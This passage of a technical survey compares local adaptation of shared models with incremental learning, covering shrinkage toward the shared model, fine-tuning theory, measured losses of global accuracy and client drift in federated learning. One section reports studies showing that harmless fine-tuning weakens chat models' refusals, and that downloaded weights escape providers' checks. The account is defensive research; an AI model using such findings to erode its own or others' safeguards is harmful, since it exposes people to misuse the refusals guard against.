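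The rule that old losses must not rise would forbid any adaptation here. The shared model already has the lowest possible average loss on this sentence, so every step towards "Ohio" raises it. *Personalization of Deep Learning* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2019) makes the same point about classification. If a user's data and the general data contain the same inputs with different labels, moving the model towards the user's labels must reduce its accuracy on the general data.

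Experiments in incremental learning mostly avoid this conflict because their tasks have compatible answers. A network can learn to read a 2 without changing its answer for a 0, so the forgetting is a side effect that a better method could prevent. In local adaptation, the right answer for one user can differ from the global one, so some loss of global accuracy can be a necessary part of adapting.

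### Weighing one user against everybody

Brasher, Roth and Wagle (2018), in *Sometimes You Want to Go Where Everybody Knows Your Name*, put both aims into a single measure. If X is one user's data, D is all users' data and M is that user's model, the measure is

α × L(X, M) + (1 − α) × L(D, M)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and lower values are better. At α = 0 only the general data counts, and at α = 1 only the user's does. They describe α as how much catastrophic forgetting one will allow the model for the sake of personalisation.

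Suppose a model has a single weight, w. Let the loss on everybody's data be ½w², which is lowest at the shared optimum, w = 0, and the loss on the user's data be ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. If the user's loss has weight α and everybody's has weight 1 − α, the weighted sum is lowest at w = α. With α = 0.5, both losses are 0.125. With α = 0.9, the user's loss falls to 0.005 and everybody's rises to 0.405.

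Brasher and colleagues tried the measure on sentences labelled as positive or negative. They took the 400 words that best signalled either opinion, divided them among two to eight simulated users, and gave each user the sentences containing that user's words. They then trained a small network from scratch for each user. With eight users, a user's own network scored 79.5% on that user's sentences and 69.7% on everyone's. Averaging the predictions of all eight networks scored about 77.3% and 77.2%. The user's own network therefore gains 2.2 points on the user's sentences and loses 7.5 on everyone's. If α is the weight given to the user's sentences, the two options tie when 2.2α = 7.5(1 − α), which gives α = 0.77. Below that weight, the average scores higher on the measure.

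With five users the break-even value was about 0.92, and with two or three users the average was slightly better even on the user's own sentences. The users were designed to be extreme, with hardly any overlap in the words that signalled their opinions. Each user's model was also trained only on that user's data instead of being adapted from a shared model.

The measure is awkward to compute because a phone doesn't hold other people's data, and sending the owner's model to other phones for testing could reveal something about the owner. Brasher and colleagues suggest using a public dataset, or data from people who have agreed to share it, in place of D.

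They also interpret the general term in two ways, which lead to different choices of α. If other people's data matters for its own sake, α is a policy choice, and more data from the user is no reason to change it. But the general term can also express a prior belief about a user whose habits are still largely unknown, in which case other people's data serves only to lower the user's loss. On that interpretation, Brasher and colleagues advise raising α slowly as the user's data accumulates, perhaps at whatever rate gives the lowest loss on held-out text from the user.

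### How much the shared model should count

In incremental learning, the old data matters for its own sake. Suppose the old task works best with a weight of 0 and the new task with a weight of 1, and the two have equal curvature and equal importance. The best compromise is 0.5. More data on the new task can make the estimate of its best weight more precise, but the compromise stays at 0.5 even with 10 million new examples. If the objective weighted examples equally instead of tasks, the compromise would move toward 1 as new examples arrived, but very slowly if the old task is large. After a million old examples and 36 new ones, the best weight would be 0.000036.

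For a single user, the target is the user's own best weight, and the difficulty is that the phone doesn't know it. Let users' best weights vary around the shared value with variance T, and let each example reveal the user's best weight plus noise of variance S. The average of n examples then has an error variance of S/n. The best estimate puts a share

T / (T + S/n)

of its weight on the user's own average and the rest on the shared value. Ozkara, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *A Generative Framework for Personalized Learning and Estimation*, derive this formula as a simple extension of a classical result in statistics, the James–Stein estimator. The surprise in that result was that data about other people can improve an estimate about one person, even though each person's value was drawn independently.

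With T = 1 and S = 4, and enough users to fix the shared value precisely, the formula gives the following.

| Examples from the user | Best weight on the user's own data | Expected squared error, shared value only | Own data only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

If the shared value is 0 and the user's examples average 1, the second column also gives the weight the adapted copy should have. With one example, the phone's copy should stay close to the shared model, because a single noisy example is a worse guide than other people's habits. With 36 examples, the shared model hardly matters. The pull towards the shared model therefore guards against the noise in small samples, and it fades as data arrives. The best λ in Ditto follows the same rule.

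Ozkara and colleagues give an example in which clients hardly differ, with 10,000 clients, 100 examples each, a noise variance of 10 and a variance between clients of 0.001. The mixture's error is then about 1% of the error from using each client's data alone. They also prove that no other estimator has a lower worst-case error in this model.

Elastic weight consolidation and local adaptation can both be derived from Bayes' rule with a Gaussian prior, so their penalties look much the same, but the priors mean different things. In elastic weight consolidation, the prior describes what the old data implies about one set of weights that must fit every task, so each additional old example makes it stiffer. In local adaptation, the prior describes how widely users are spread around the shared value. Training the shared model on ten times as many people locates the centre of that spread more precisely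 but doesn't bring the people closer together. The prior's stiffness therefore stays at 1/T, where T is the variance between users, however much old data there was, and enough data from the user will outweigh it.

### When a client has fewer examples than weights

Real models have far more weights than one user has examples. Cheng and colleagues analysed this case with linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Let γ be the number of weights divided by the user's number of examples (more than 1), r the distance between the user's best weights and the shared ones, and σ² the variance of the noise. They assume many clients, so that averaging removes almost all the noise from the shared model. In the simplest case, where the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the expected errors are

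shared model: r²

fine-tuned copy: r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The fine-tuned copy's error has two parts. Bias is the error that remains because the copy hasn't moved far enough towards the user, and variance is the error from fitting noise. The bias is below r² because the user's examples determine a fraction 1/γ of the directions in which the weights can move. In the other directions the copy keeps the shared weights, because gradient descent goes to the solution nearest them, as it did in the two-weight model. Plain fine-tuning therefore retains a good deal of the shared model even without a penalty on changing the weights.

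Fine-tuning beats the shared model only if σ² is less than r²(γ − 1)/γ. If the noise is greater than that, the copy learns mostly noise. Adding Ditto's distance penalty reduces the problem. Its best strength here is λ = σ²γ/r². Take a user with half as many examples as the model has weights (γ = 2), at distance r = 1:

| Noise variance σ² | Error of the shared model | Fine-tuned without a penalty | Fine-tuned with the best penalty |
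|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

With little noise, plain fine-tuning helps and the penalty adds a small gain. With more noise, plain fine-tuning is worse than not adapting, but fine-tuning with the penalty is better than both. Cheng and colleagues prove that the copy with the best penalty always beats the shared model in this setting.

Their theory also predicts that if each client trains until its copy converges, Per-FedAvg should do no better than plain fine-tuning, and pFedMe no better than fine-tuning with a penalty. They tested this on two image and two text datasets by retraining the last layer of a pre-trained network. Plain fine-tuning, penalised fine-tuning and Per-FedAvg had similar accuracy, and all three beat both the shared model and each client training alone. pFedMe did worse than these three on three of the four datasets. In the tests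 that varied the number of local steps, accuracy kept rising with more steps. However, this setting favours the theory because training one layer is close to the linear problem they analysed. In a full network, long local training can also change the features.

*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler rule. Up to constant factors, either the shared model or purely local training achieves the best possible worst-case error. The shared model is best when the squared distance between users' best weights and their average is below about one divided by the number of examples per user, and local training is best above that. A developer who doesn't know the distance can train both models, test them and use the better one.

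Constant factors matter to a phone's owner. In the table with T = 1 and S = 4, the better choice switches from the shared value to the user's own data at four examples, where both have an error of 1 and the best mixture has an error of 0.5. In this example, choosing the better of the two at most doubles the mixture's error, so the choice can still be optimal in a theorem that ignores constant factors. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that the two simple methods are enough in practice. Their proofs also assume losses with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which deep networks don't have.

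*PFA* (Liu, Guo and Chen, 2021) guards against small samples by letting similar clients adapt together, rather than by holding each copy near the shared model. Each client sends the server a summary of how often parts of the shared network output zero on its data. The server groups clients with similar summaries and runs federated averaging within each group. Four users with identical habits and four examples each would then have the equivalent of 16 examples, which lowers the best weight on the shared model from 0.5 to 0.2. The method beat earlier forms of local adaptation by up to 8.34%, though on datasets built from groups of clients whose data matched.

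### Anti-forgetting methods as tools for adaptation

If the retention term only guards against small samples, methods from incremental learning should help an adapted copy when data is scarce and matter little otherwise. Yu and colleagues tested two such methods, elastic weight consolidation and distillation, on 80,000 Reddit users, treating the text of all users as the old task and one user's text as the new one. Elastic weight consolidation used importance scores from a public dataset and was meant to stop the copy from forgetting the old task. In distillation, the shared model was the teacher and the copy was the student. The researchers measured success only on the last tenth of each user's posts, so preserving accuracy on other people's text counted only if it also improved results on that user's posts.

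With the ordinary shared model, neither method beat retraining only the top layer. Elastic weight consolidation helped with the shared models that privacy noise or medians had damaged, and the users who gained were those whose models were poor when trained on their own data alone. Yu and colleagues suspect that these users write sentences like everyone else's but have few of them. The sample-size formula gives such users a strong pull toward the shared model, but it doesn't explain why the advantage appeared only with the damaged shared models.

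Retraining only the top layer already strictly limits change, so the result shows only that the more elaborate limits weren't needed. The step size mattered at least as much. In a trial on 1,000 users, fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 20.58% with a step size of 0.1, 20.99% with 1 and 18.28% with 10.

Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023), in *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, repeated the Reddit test on about 18,500 users, with a shared model trained for fewer rounds. They compared each model's accuracy with that of a model the user had trained alone.

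| Model | Average lead over training alone | Users for whom training alone was better |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no adaptation | 14.2 points | 53 |
| Top layer retrained | 15.9 points | 0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 16.0 points | 0 |
| Distillation | 15.5 points | 0 |

Adaptation gained 1.4 to 1.9 points, and the choice of method changed the result by about half a point. On handwritten characters, the adapted models were no better than the shared one. Iacob and colleagues also used distillation during the second half of shared training. Before adaptation, this cut from 53 to 27 the number of users who did better with a model trained only on their own data. But after adaptation, the models were no better than those adapted from the ordinary shared model.

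Elastic weight consolidation can also reduce accuracy. In one of the Ditto experiments, Li and colleagues had half of the clients train on wrong labels. Compared with plain fine-tuning, elastic weight consolidation raised accuracy on handwriting from 73.4% to 75.6% but lowered it on celebrity photographs from 72.1% to 64.2%. A penalty that keeps a local copy close to a corrupted shared model can preserve the shared model's faults as well as its knowledge.

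Importance scores help less here than in incremental learning, likely because they measure how much the old data depends on each weight. According to the theory of local adaptation, the relevant quantity is how much users differ in that weight. The weights that determine which state follows "I live in the state of" could be very important to everybody's data and still be exactly the ones that each phone should change.

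Schneider and Vlachos write that methods against forgetting could be valuable for personalisation, but that developers must apply them with great care because they might conflict with the aim of adapting the model to one person. Their stated goal is the highest accuracy on that person's data while maintaining a minimum accuracy on the general data.

One experiment used handwritten digits from 100 people, with some flipped to make the task harder. A network trained without the user's digits scored 98.0% on them and 97.9% on general data. Fine-tuning on the user's digits for 300 steps raised personal accuracy to 98.3% and left general accuracy unchanged. Taking every other training batch from the user gave the best personal accuracy, 98.4%, but general accuracy fell to 96.8%. Not all of that fall is forgetting, because this network also saw only half as much general data in each pass. The personal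 gains are tiny, but the results show that adaptation can leave general accuracy unchanged or lower it by more than personal accuracy rises.

### Is the forgetting deliberate?

People who adapt a model locally can have several attitudes toward forgetting, and the most common is indifference rather than a wish for the model to forget. The objective R_k has no term for other people's data, so training doesn't preserve accuracy on that data, but it is not designed to reduce it either. In the keyboard example, nobody wanted the phone to get worse at legal English, and the owner would have had no reason to refuse a method that kept that ability without any drawbacks.

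Deliberately removing what a model has learned is a separate aim with its own methods. Liu, Liu and Stone describe a robot that learns to help its owner through a medical treatment. After recovering, the owner wants no trace of the treatment to remain when a friend visits. Their standard is exact unlearning, which means that the model after deletion must follow the same probability distribution as a model trained without the deleted data, so nobody examining the robot could tell that it had ever learned the task.

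Catastrophic forgetting doesn't meet this standard. The owner may want the knowledge removed immediately, but ordinary forgetting takes further training and can leave traces, as the experiments on fast relearning showed. Deliberately making the model bad at the task doesn't meet the standard either, because unusually poor answers can reveal that something was removed. Liu, Liu and Stone instead save extra models so that the robot can discard what it learned from a temporary task, which takes more storage.

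Such removal also usually deletes the knowledge that catastrophic forgetting leaves intact. The robot's owner wants to delete what is personal and keep everything else. Likewise, resetting a model after test-time training or removing a user's LoRA adapter discards the adaptation and restores the shared model. Fine-tuning that erodes a shared model's general abilities instead leaves the personal knowledge in place.

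Other researchers, including Yu and colleagues, regard forgetting as a fault even in a personal copy. Brasher and colleagues explain that a word missing from a new user's data may be one the user hasn't typed yet, and a general model may already know it. Local adaptation is therefore better described as tolerating forgetting than as seeking it, and how much it should tolerate depends on what the user will need later.

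Incremental learning isn't always strict about forgetting. Researchers have long measured how fast a network relearns old material, and some would accept a drop in accuracy if the network recovers quickly. Liu, Liu and Stone write that forgetting is not always bad, since compressing or discarding old knowledge can leave room for new. Online elastic weight consolidation has a decay factor that lets the network gradually forget old tasks. Liu, Liu and Stone also write the general objective for replay with weight β on the new task and 1 − β on the stored examples of old ones, which is close to the measure with α.

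These examples show that both fields involve forgetting, but their aims still differ. In incremental learning, fast relearning is valuable because the old task may come back, and a model that recovers in ten steps will handle it better than one that needs a thousand. The old task still matters, even if a short delay is acceptable. A phone that has adapted to its owner will probably never have to serve a stranger in Texas, so how fast it could relearn the stranger's habits is irrelevant. If the owner needs the general model again, the phone can download it. Similarly, a developer of a replay method chooses β for the best result over all tasks, while the best α for a phone is the one that works best on its owner's future text.

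The distinction weakens when the old data comes from the same user. Someone who writes work reports all week and family messages at the weekend will soon need the model to handle both again. A copy of the model that adapts to each in turn faces the ordinary problem of incremental learning, since it has to learn one task without losing the other.

| | Incremental learning | Local adaptation |
|---|---|---|
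| Objective | Lowest average loss over all tasks so far | Lowest expected loss on one client's future data |
| Weights | One set for every task | A separate copy for each client |
| Main measures | Final average accuracy and forgetting | Local accuracy |
| Purpose of a retention term | To protect the old tasks | To guard against a small or noisy sample |
| Best pull towards the old weights as new data grows | Stays the same if tasks count equally | Fades towards zero |
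| Old and new data call for opposite answers | The model must compromise or learn which task it faces | The client's answer takes priority |
| Loss on data the client will never see | A fault | No cost to the client |
| Recovery of lost knowledge | Needs old data, a saved model or relearning | The client can return to the shared model |

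## What a locally adapted model loses, in measurements

Testing an adapted copy only on its own client's data doesn't measure how much worse it became on other clients' data. *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025) reports an experiment in which 100 clients trained a shared adapter for a language model on newspaper text, and each then trained its own copy for one more pass through its share of the text. Average perplexity on the clients' own held-out text improved from 92.5 to 81.3 (lower is better), while clients that trained alone reached only 142.3. Measuring what the copies lost requires testing them again on data from all clients.

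### Fifteen people and eight activities

Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026), in *FedAvg for HAR*, ran both tests on a human activity recognition (HAR) network, which identifies what a person is doing from acceleration sensors worn on the body. Fifteen volunteers walked, ran, sat, stood, lay down, jumped, and climbed up and down stairs. The researchers cut the recordings into short windows, 1,420 to 1,920 per person, and used 80% of each person's windows for training and 20% for testing. Local accuracy is the score on a person's own test windows, and global accuracy is the score on all fifteen people's test windows combined.

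The shared model was trained with 200 rounds of federated averaging. Each client then adapted a copy with five more passes through its own data. The shared model scored 0.81 globally, compared with 0.89 for a model trained on everyone's data in one place. The adapted copies scored above 0.8 locally, better on average than the shared model did on the same people, but only 0.55 to 0.70 globally. Five passes through one person's recordings therefore lowered global accuracy by 0.11 to 0.26. The loss on other people's data is slightly larger, because about a fifteenth of the global test set is the client's own data.

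The copies still kept part of what the shared model had learned from other people. Models that each person trained alone scored 0.3 to 0.6 globally.

### Accuracy before and after adaptation

Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, tested image classifiers immediately before and after their final adaptation. They used two datasets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, which they divided among 20 clients. They drew each class's shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to split something at random into uneven parts. Its parameter sets how uneven the parts are. At 0.3, every client gets a lopsided mix of classes, and at 0.1, most clients get little more than a few classes. FedRS has satellite and aerial images in 15 classes, from eight collections, spread over 135 clients.

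Local accuracy here is the score of a client's copy of the model on that client's test images, which follow its own mix of classes. Global accuracy is the same copy's score on a common test set where all classes count equally. A third score covers only the classes missing from the client's training data. The table uses the 0.3 split for CIFAR-100.

| Data | Method | Local accuracy | Global accuracy | Classes missing from the client's data |
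|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | FedETF, adapts all weights | 39.1% → 46.2% | 38.8% → 25.6% | 36.9% → 14.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | pFedGM, adapts only the classifier | 32.1% → 45.5% | 32.4% → 25.4% | 31.0% → 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedGRC | 55.5% → 55.6% | 56.0% → 55.7% | 55.7% → 55.8% |
| FedRS | FedETF | 60.0% → 75.7% | 60.6% → 35.4% | 59.3% → 17.0% |
| FedRS | pFedGM | 57.8% → 67.3% | 56.4% → 42.4% | 52.5% → 10.1% |
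| FedRS | FedGRC | 87.7% → 89.1% | 86.9% → 87.1% | 86.9% → 87.3% |

Of the two earlier methods, FedETF gained 7 points locally and lost 13 globally on CIFAR-100, while pFedGM gained 13 and lost 7. On FedRS, FedETF gained 16 and lost 25, and pFedGM gained 10 and lost 14. Freezing most of the network didn't prevent the global losses. pFedGM retrains only the classifier on top of frozen features, yet it lost more than FedETF on the missing classes of CIFAR-100.

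Averages also hide the clients that fare worst. For each client, Lin and colleagues took the lowest of three scores: local accuracy, accuracy on missing classes, and accuracy on the client's two rarest classes. They then averaged these minimums over the worst quarter of clients. With FedETF on CIFAR-100, adaptation lowered this average from 24.0% to 1.3%.

FedGRC, their own method, classifies a picture by the nearest class average, as iCaRL does. It adapts a client's copy by moving each class average towards the client's own. If the client has n examples of a class, the average moves n/(n + m) of the way, where m is a constant. This is the sample-size rule from the previous section, applied to one class at a time, so a class with no local examples keeps the shared average.

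FedGRC kept nearly all of its global accuracy, but adaptation added only 0.1 points of local accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on FedRS. Its high scores come mostly from a better shared model, which was enough to beat every other method locally on these two datasets, but not when the split was extreme. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a split parameter of 0.1, FedGRC scored 73.8% locally and 73.1% globally, while BTFL, the best method on local data, scored 89.5% locally and 29.6% globally. A client that will only see its own few classes would do better with BTFL.

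### Feature distortion

Some of the loss in global accuracy can be avoided without giving up local accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) compared ways of fine-tuning the same shared model on seven datasets. Each client fine-tuned for 15 passes through its own data. They define global accuracy as the average score of a client's fine-tuned copy on the test sets of all the other clients.

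The comparison covers six methods: plain fine-tuning of all the weights, the plain distance penalty, a sparse method that changes only the most relevant weights, two methods that average several fine-tuned versions, and a method that trains the output layer alone first and then all the weights. Earlier work had developed the last method for ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives local and then global accuracy for three of the six.

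| Data | Plain fine-tuning | Distance penalty | Output layer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs, 10 classes | 54.5% / 44.2% | 61.8% / 53.6% | 63.6% / 55.4% |
| Damaged photographs, 100 classes | 20.1% / 14.5% | 27.4% / 20.0% | 32.6% / 25.4% |
| Digits from five sources | 91.2% / 67.9% | 92.1% / 81.4% | 91.2% / 82.8% |
| Objects in different picture styles | 64.9% / 42.5% | 67.2% / 56.1% | 68.5% / 57.5% |
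| Chest X-rays | 76.2% / 76.3% | 76.4% / 76.6% | 77.6% / 77.5% |
| Celebrity faces | 90.6% / 73.8% | 93.7% / 81.1% | 93.2% / 83.3% |

Training the output layer first gave the best global accuracy on all six datasets. On the digits, it matched plain fine-tuning locally and beat it by 15 points globally. On the chest X-rays, the choice of method hardly mattered. The comparison doesn't show how much accuracy each method lost, because Chen and colleagues left out the unadapted shared model. They did track accuracy during fine-tuning on three kinds of data. Global accuracy kept falling as clients trained longer, whichever learning rate, sparsity or penalty strength was tested, while local accuracy rose or stayed level.

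They attribute the loss to feature distortion, meaning that local training changes the features that the network learned from everybody. They measure it as the average distance between the two versions of a picture's features:

distortion = the average, over a client's examples x, of ‖f(x; shared weights) − f(x; adapted weights)‖

where f(x) is the list of features for x.

A tiny network shows how the distortion arises. Suppose its two features are its inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output layer gives them weights of 1 and 0, so the output is x₁. For one client, the correct output is x₁ + x₂. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, one gradient step of size 0.1 on all the weights raises the second output weight to 0.1, as it should. But the step also changes the first feature from x₁ to x₁ + 0.1x₂, although that feature needed no change. If the client trains the output layer alone first,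 the second output weight rises to 1 and the error disappears, so training the whole network afterwards doesn't change the features. In a real network, some error remains after the first stage, so the features still change, but less.

Two measurements support this explanation. On the pictures in different styles, larger distortion went with larger drops in global accuracy. On the digits, Chen and colleagues also tested whether training the output layer first helps merely because it fits the local data less closely. They compared both methods at the same local training loss, using levels of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and training the output layer first gave better global accuracy at each level.

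The remedy works when clients have different kinds of images but does little when they have different classes. Chen and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among 20 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. Every method they tested on this split scored 87% to 90% locally and 17% to 18% globally, where guessing would score 10%. An output layer trained on a few classes learns to stop choosing the others, even if the features are preserved. This probably also explains why pFedGM lost so much even though its features were frozen.

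### When the shared model forgets its clients

Forgetting can start before the local stage, because a round of federated averaging with unusual clients can undo what the shared model learned from earlier clients. Fowler and AlRegib (2026) measured this in *FedKPer* on three medical image datasets, each divided among 20 to 50 simulated hospitals with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. A tenth of the hospitals took part in each of 100 rounds.

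They use two measures of forgetting. Backward transfer, adapted from incremental learning, compares the shared model's accuracy on a client's data at the end with its accuracy in the last round that client joined. Consistency measures how far accuracy falls below a peak before it recovers. If accuracy goes from a peak of 0.80 to 0.60, then 0.70, then back to 0.80, it is 25%, 12.5% and 0% below the peak in the three rounds it took to recover. The average is 12.5%, so consistency is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

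FedKPer changes both steps of federated averaging, local training and combining the clients' models. During local training, a distillation term keeps the client model's outputs close to the shared model's. The strength of this term is 1 divided by the shared model's loss on that client's data, capped at 10, so the shared model has less influence on a client when it does badly on that client's patients. The server then gives more weight to clients whose models are accurate on their own training data and whose data covers many classes evenly.

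| Images | Method | Shared model's accuracy | Backward transfer | Consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Federated averaging | 0.409 | −0.255 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Blood cells | FedKPer | 0.645 | −0.127 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| Abdominal scans, front view | Federated averaging | 0.568 | −0.077 | 0.818 | 0.844 |
| Abdominal scans, front view | FedKPer | 0.660 | −0.013 | 0.924 | 0.889 |
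| Abdominal scans, side view | Federated averaging | 0.445 | −0.103 | 0.811 | 0.686 |
| Abdominal scans, side view | FedKPer | 0.517 | −0.024 | 0.899 | 0.736 |

FedKPer forgot much less than federated averaging and improved local accuracy, but it wasn't always the best choice for a hospital concerned only with its own patients. On the blood cell data, another method, FedALA, reached a local accuracy of 0.899, though its shared model scored only 0.516. Fowler and AlRegib's "global accuracy" also measures the shared model, so their results show that clients can start from a better model, but not how much a hospital's own copy loses on other hospitals' patients.

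### When the client pays for the loss

A fall in global accuracy harms the client only if the client later needs what the copy has lost. This can happen when there is too little local data. Lin and colleagues tried a version of FedGRC that used each client's own class averages without pulling them towards the shared ones. On CIFAR-100, local accuracy rose from 55.5% to 57.3%, but accuracy on each client's two rarest classes fell from 57.8% to 1.2%. On FedRS, rare-class accuracy fell from 87.1% to 44.4%, again while local accuracy rose. An average of two or three pictures describes a class poorly. The damage doesn't show up in local accuracy because these classes are just as rare in the client's test data. A hospital could adopt such a copy because of its test score and then miss the next case of an uncommon disease.

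*Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* reports that large pre-trained models can also do worse after fine-tuning than with no tuning when a few classes are common and many are rare. It proposes freezing the shared model and adding each client's corrections on top.

Another danger is a class that is absent from the client's training data and turns up later. The figures from Lin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often that has to happen before adaptation becomes a mistake. On FedRS, FedETF gained 15.8 points on the client's usual mix of pictures and lost 42.3 on missing classes. If a share s of future pictures comes from missing classes, the net change in accuracy is

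15.8 × (1 − s) − 42.3 × s

which is zero at s = 0.27. The same sum gives 0.24 for FedETF on CIFAR-100, and 0.35 and 0.18 for pFedGM on CIFAR-100 and FedRS. So the average client still gains if up to about a fifth of what it meets is entirely new, even though global accuracy has dropped by 7 to 25 points. The estimate assumes that accuracy on each kind of picture stays as measured, and it counts all mistakes as equal, which a hospital would not.

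People also change their habits. Peretti and colleagues came close to testing this by removing one activity from each person's data before training, such as all of one volunteer's running, and then testing the models on the removed recordings. The shared model, which had learned the activity from other people, beat the adapted copy for all fifteen volunteers. Models trained only on one person's data scored zero. The adapted copies' global accuracy was again 0.55 to 0.70, so that measure did not reveal the problem.

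Somebody who takes up running after a year of walking would be in much the same position. The experiment is harsher than most real changes, though, because habits usually shift gradually and a copy that keeps training would soon see some of the new activity. Peretti and colleagues suggest keeping the shared model available to recognise unusual activities.

The loss does no harm if the client's future data resembles its past data. For example, an activity tracker can get worse at recognising when fourteen other people are climbing stairs and still work as well for its owner.

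### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

This reasoning assumes that only the client bears the loss, which isn't true of every ability. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes and other serious harm. If a company customises such a model and the refusals weaken, the company's test of its own task won't detect the change, and the people at risk are those whom someone misusing the model might hurt.

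In 2023, Qi and colleagues drew wide attention to how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) summarises their tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. Fine-tuning on a very small number of deliberately harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in both models, and fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them.

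Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated the harmless case on a much larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The share of harmful requests that a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. The kind of training data affected this share most. General instructions with helpful answers raised it by that much in 54 of 63 models fine-tuned with LoRA, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed it by only a few points. Full fine-tuning raised the share more than LoRA did in the two models where they tried both.

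Even the safer kind of data can weaken refusals. In the same study, training on mathematics weakened them considerably in OLMo-2-13B but not in Llama-3.1-8B. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to protect refusals during fine-tuning, reports that they weakened substantially in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same mathematics problems. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the conflict. Results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in one case. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) raises the same concern from a study of 150 checkpoints, so one safety test of one fine-tuned model is weak evidence.

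The fine-tuned models still encoded which requests were harmful. Cao and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the original models' internal activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models. At the last position before the answer begins, the gap between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The classifier did less well on requests from sources it had not been fitted to, but the contrast between the two positions remained. This test shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

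Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could raise the rate of unsafe answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They measured how sensitive each behaviour was to weight changes using the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses. After fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusals in part of the last layer had grown 11.2 times, compared with 1.2 times for the science questions. A few safety examples restored most of the refusals, as one would expect if the knowledge was still there. LoRA reduced the early damage but protected less as the training data grew.

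Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service can check the result before anyone uses it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks any that fail too often in even one category. Microsoft screens the customer's training data and then tests the finished model. Screening can't catch the problem that Cao and colleagues describe, because the data contains nothing harmful, so testing the finished model matters more.

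These checks cover only models that stay on the provider's servers, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it without them. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum. Cao and colleagues trained on public datasets rather than on one person's messages, so their results don't show how much an adapter for a single user would weaken refusals.

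## Systems that must both adapt and remember

When a client trains its copy of a shared model on its own data, the copy usually gets worse on other clients' data. This does little harm if the client keeps the copy for itself, unless its needs change. In federated averaging, though, the client sends its changes back to the server, which averages them into the model that every client receives next. The loss is then a problem, because the copy is used to build a model for everyone.

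### Client drift

The two clients share a single weight w. Client A's loss is 2w², client B's is 0.5(w − 1)², and the best shared weight is 0.2. Federated averaging finds this value if each client takes one small step per round. If each trains until its loss stops falling, A returns 0 and B returns 1 in every round, so the average stays at 0.5, where the mean loss is 0.31 instead of 0.20. Researchers call this client drift. A server could prevent it by averaging after every step, but that would require far too many uploads.

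Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, observed drift in an image classifier. They divided CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, very unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The shared model's accuracy on a class it had recognised well often dropped sharply from one round to the next, but accuracy stayed steady when every client had an even mix of classes. During local training, each client's copy of the model improved on the classes that client held and got much worse on the others, and averaging the copies did not restore the lost accuracy.

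Legate, Caccia and Belilovsky (2023), in *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning*, measure the loss between pairs of clients. For clients i and k, it is

accuracy of the shared model on k's data − accuracy of i's copy on k's data

with the shared model tested just before i trains and the copy just after. In some pairs, particularly those with no classes in common, the copy's accuracy on the other client's data collapsed completely.

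Not all of the usual remedies from incremental learning transfer to federated learning. Replay would need other clients' data, which is meant to stay private. Weight penalties and distillation need only models, and researchers have tried both.

### A weight penalty for every other client

Shoham, Avidor and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Forgetting in Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*, adapted elastic weight consolidation by treating each client as a task. In their method, FedCurv, client k minimises

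L_k(θ) + λ × the sum, over every other client j and every weight i, of F_j,i (w_i − w_j,i)²

L_k is client k's loss, w_j,i is the value of weight i in client j's copy at the end of the last round, and F_j,i is the Fisher importance of that weight on client j's data.

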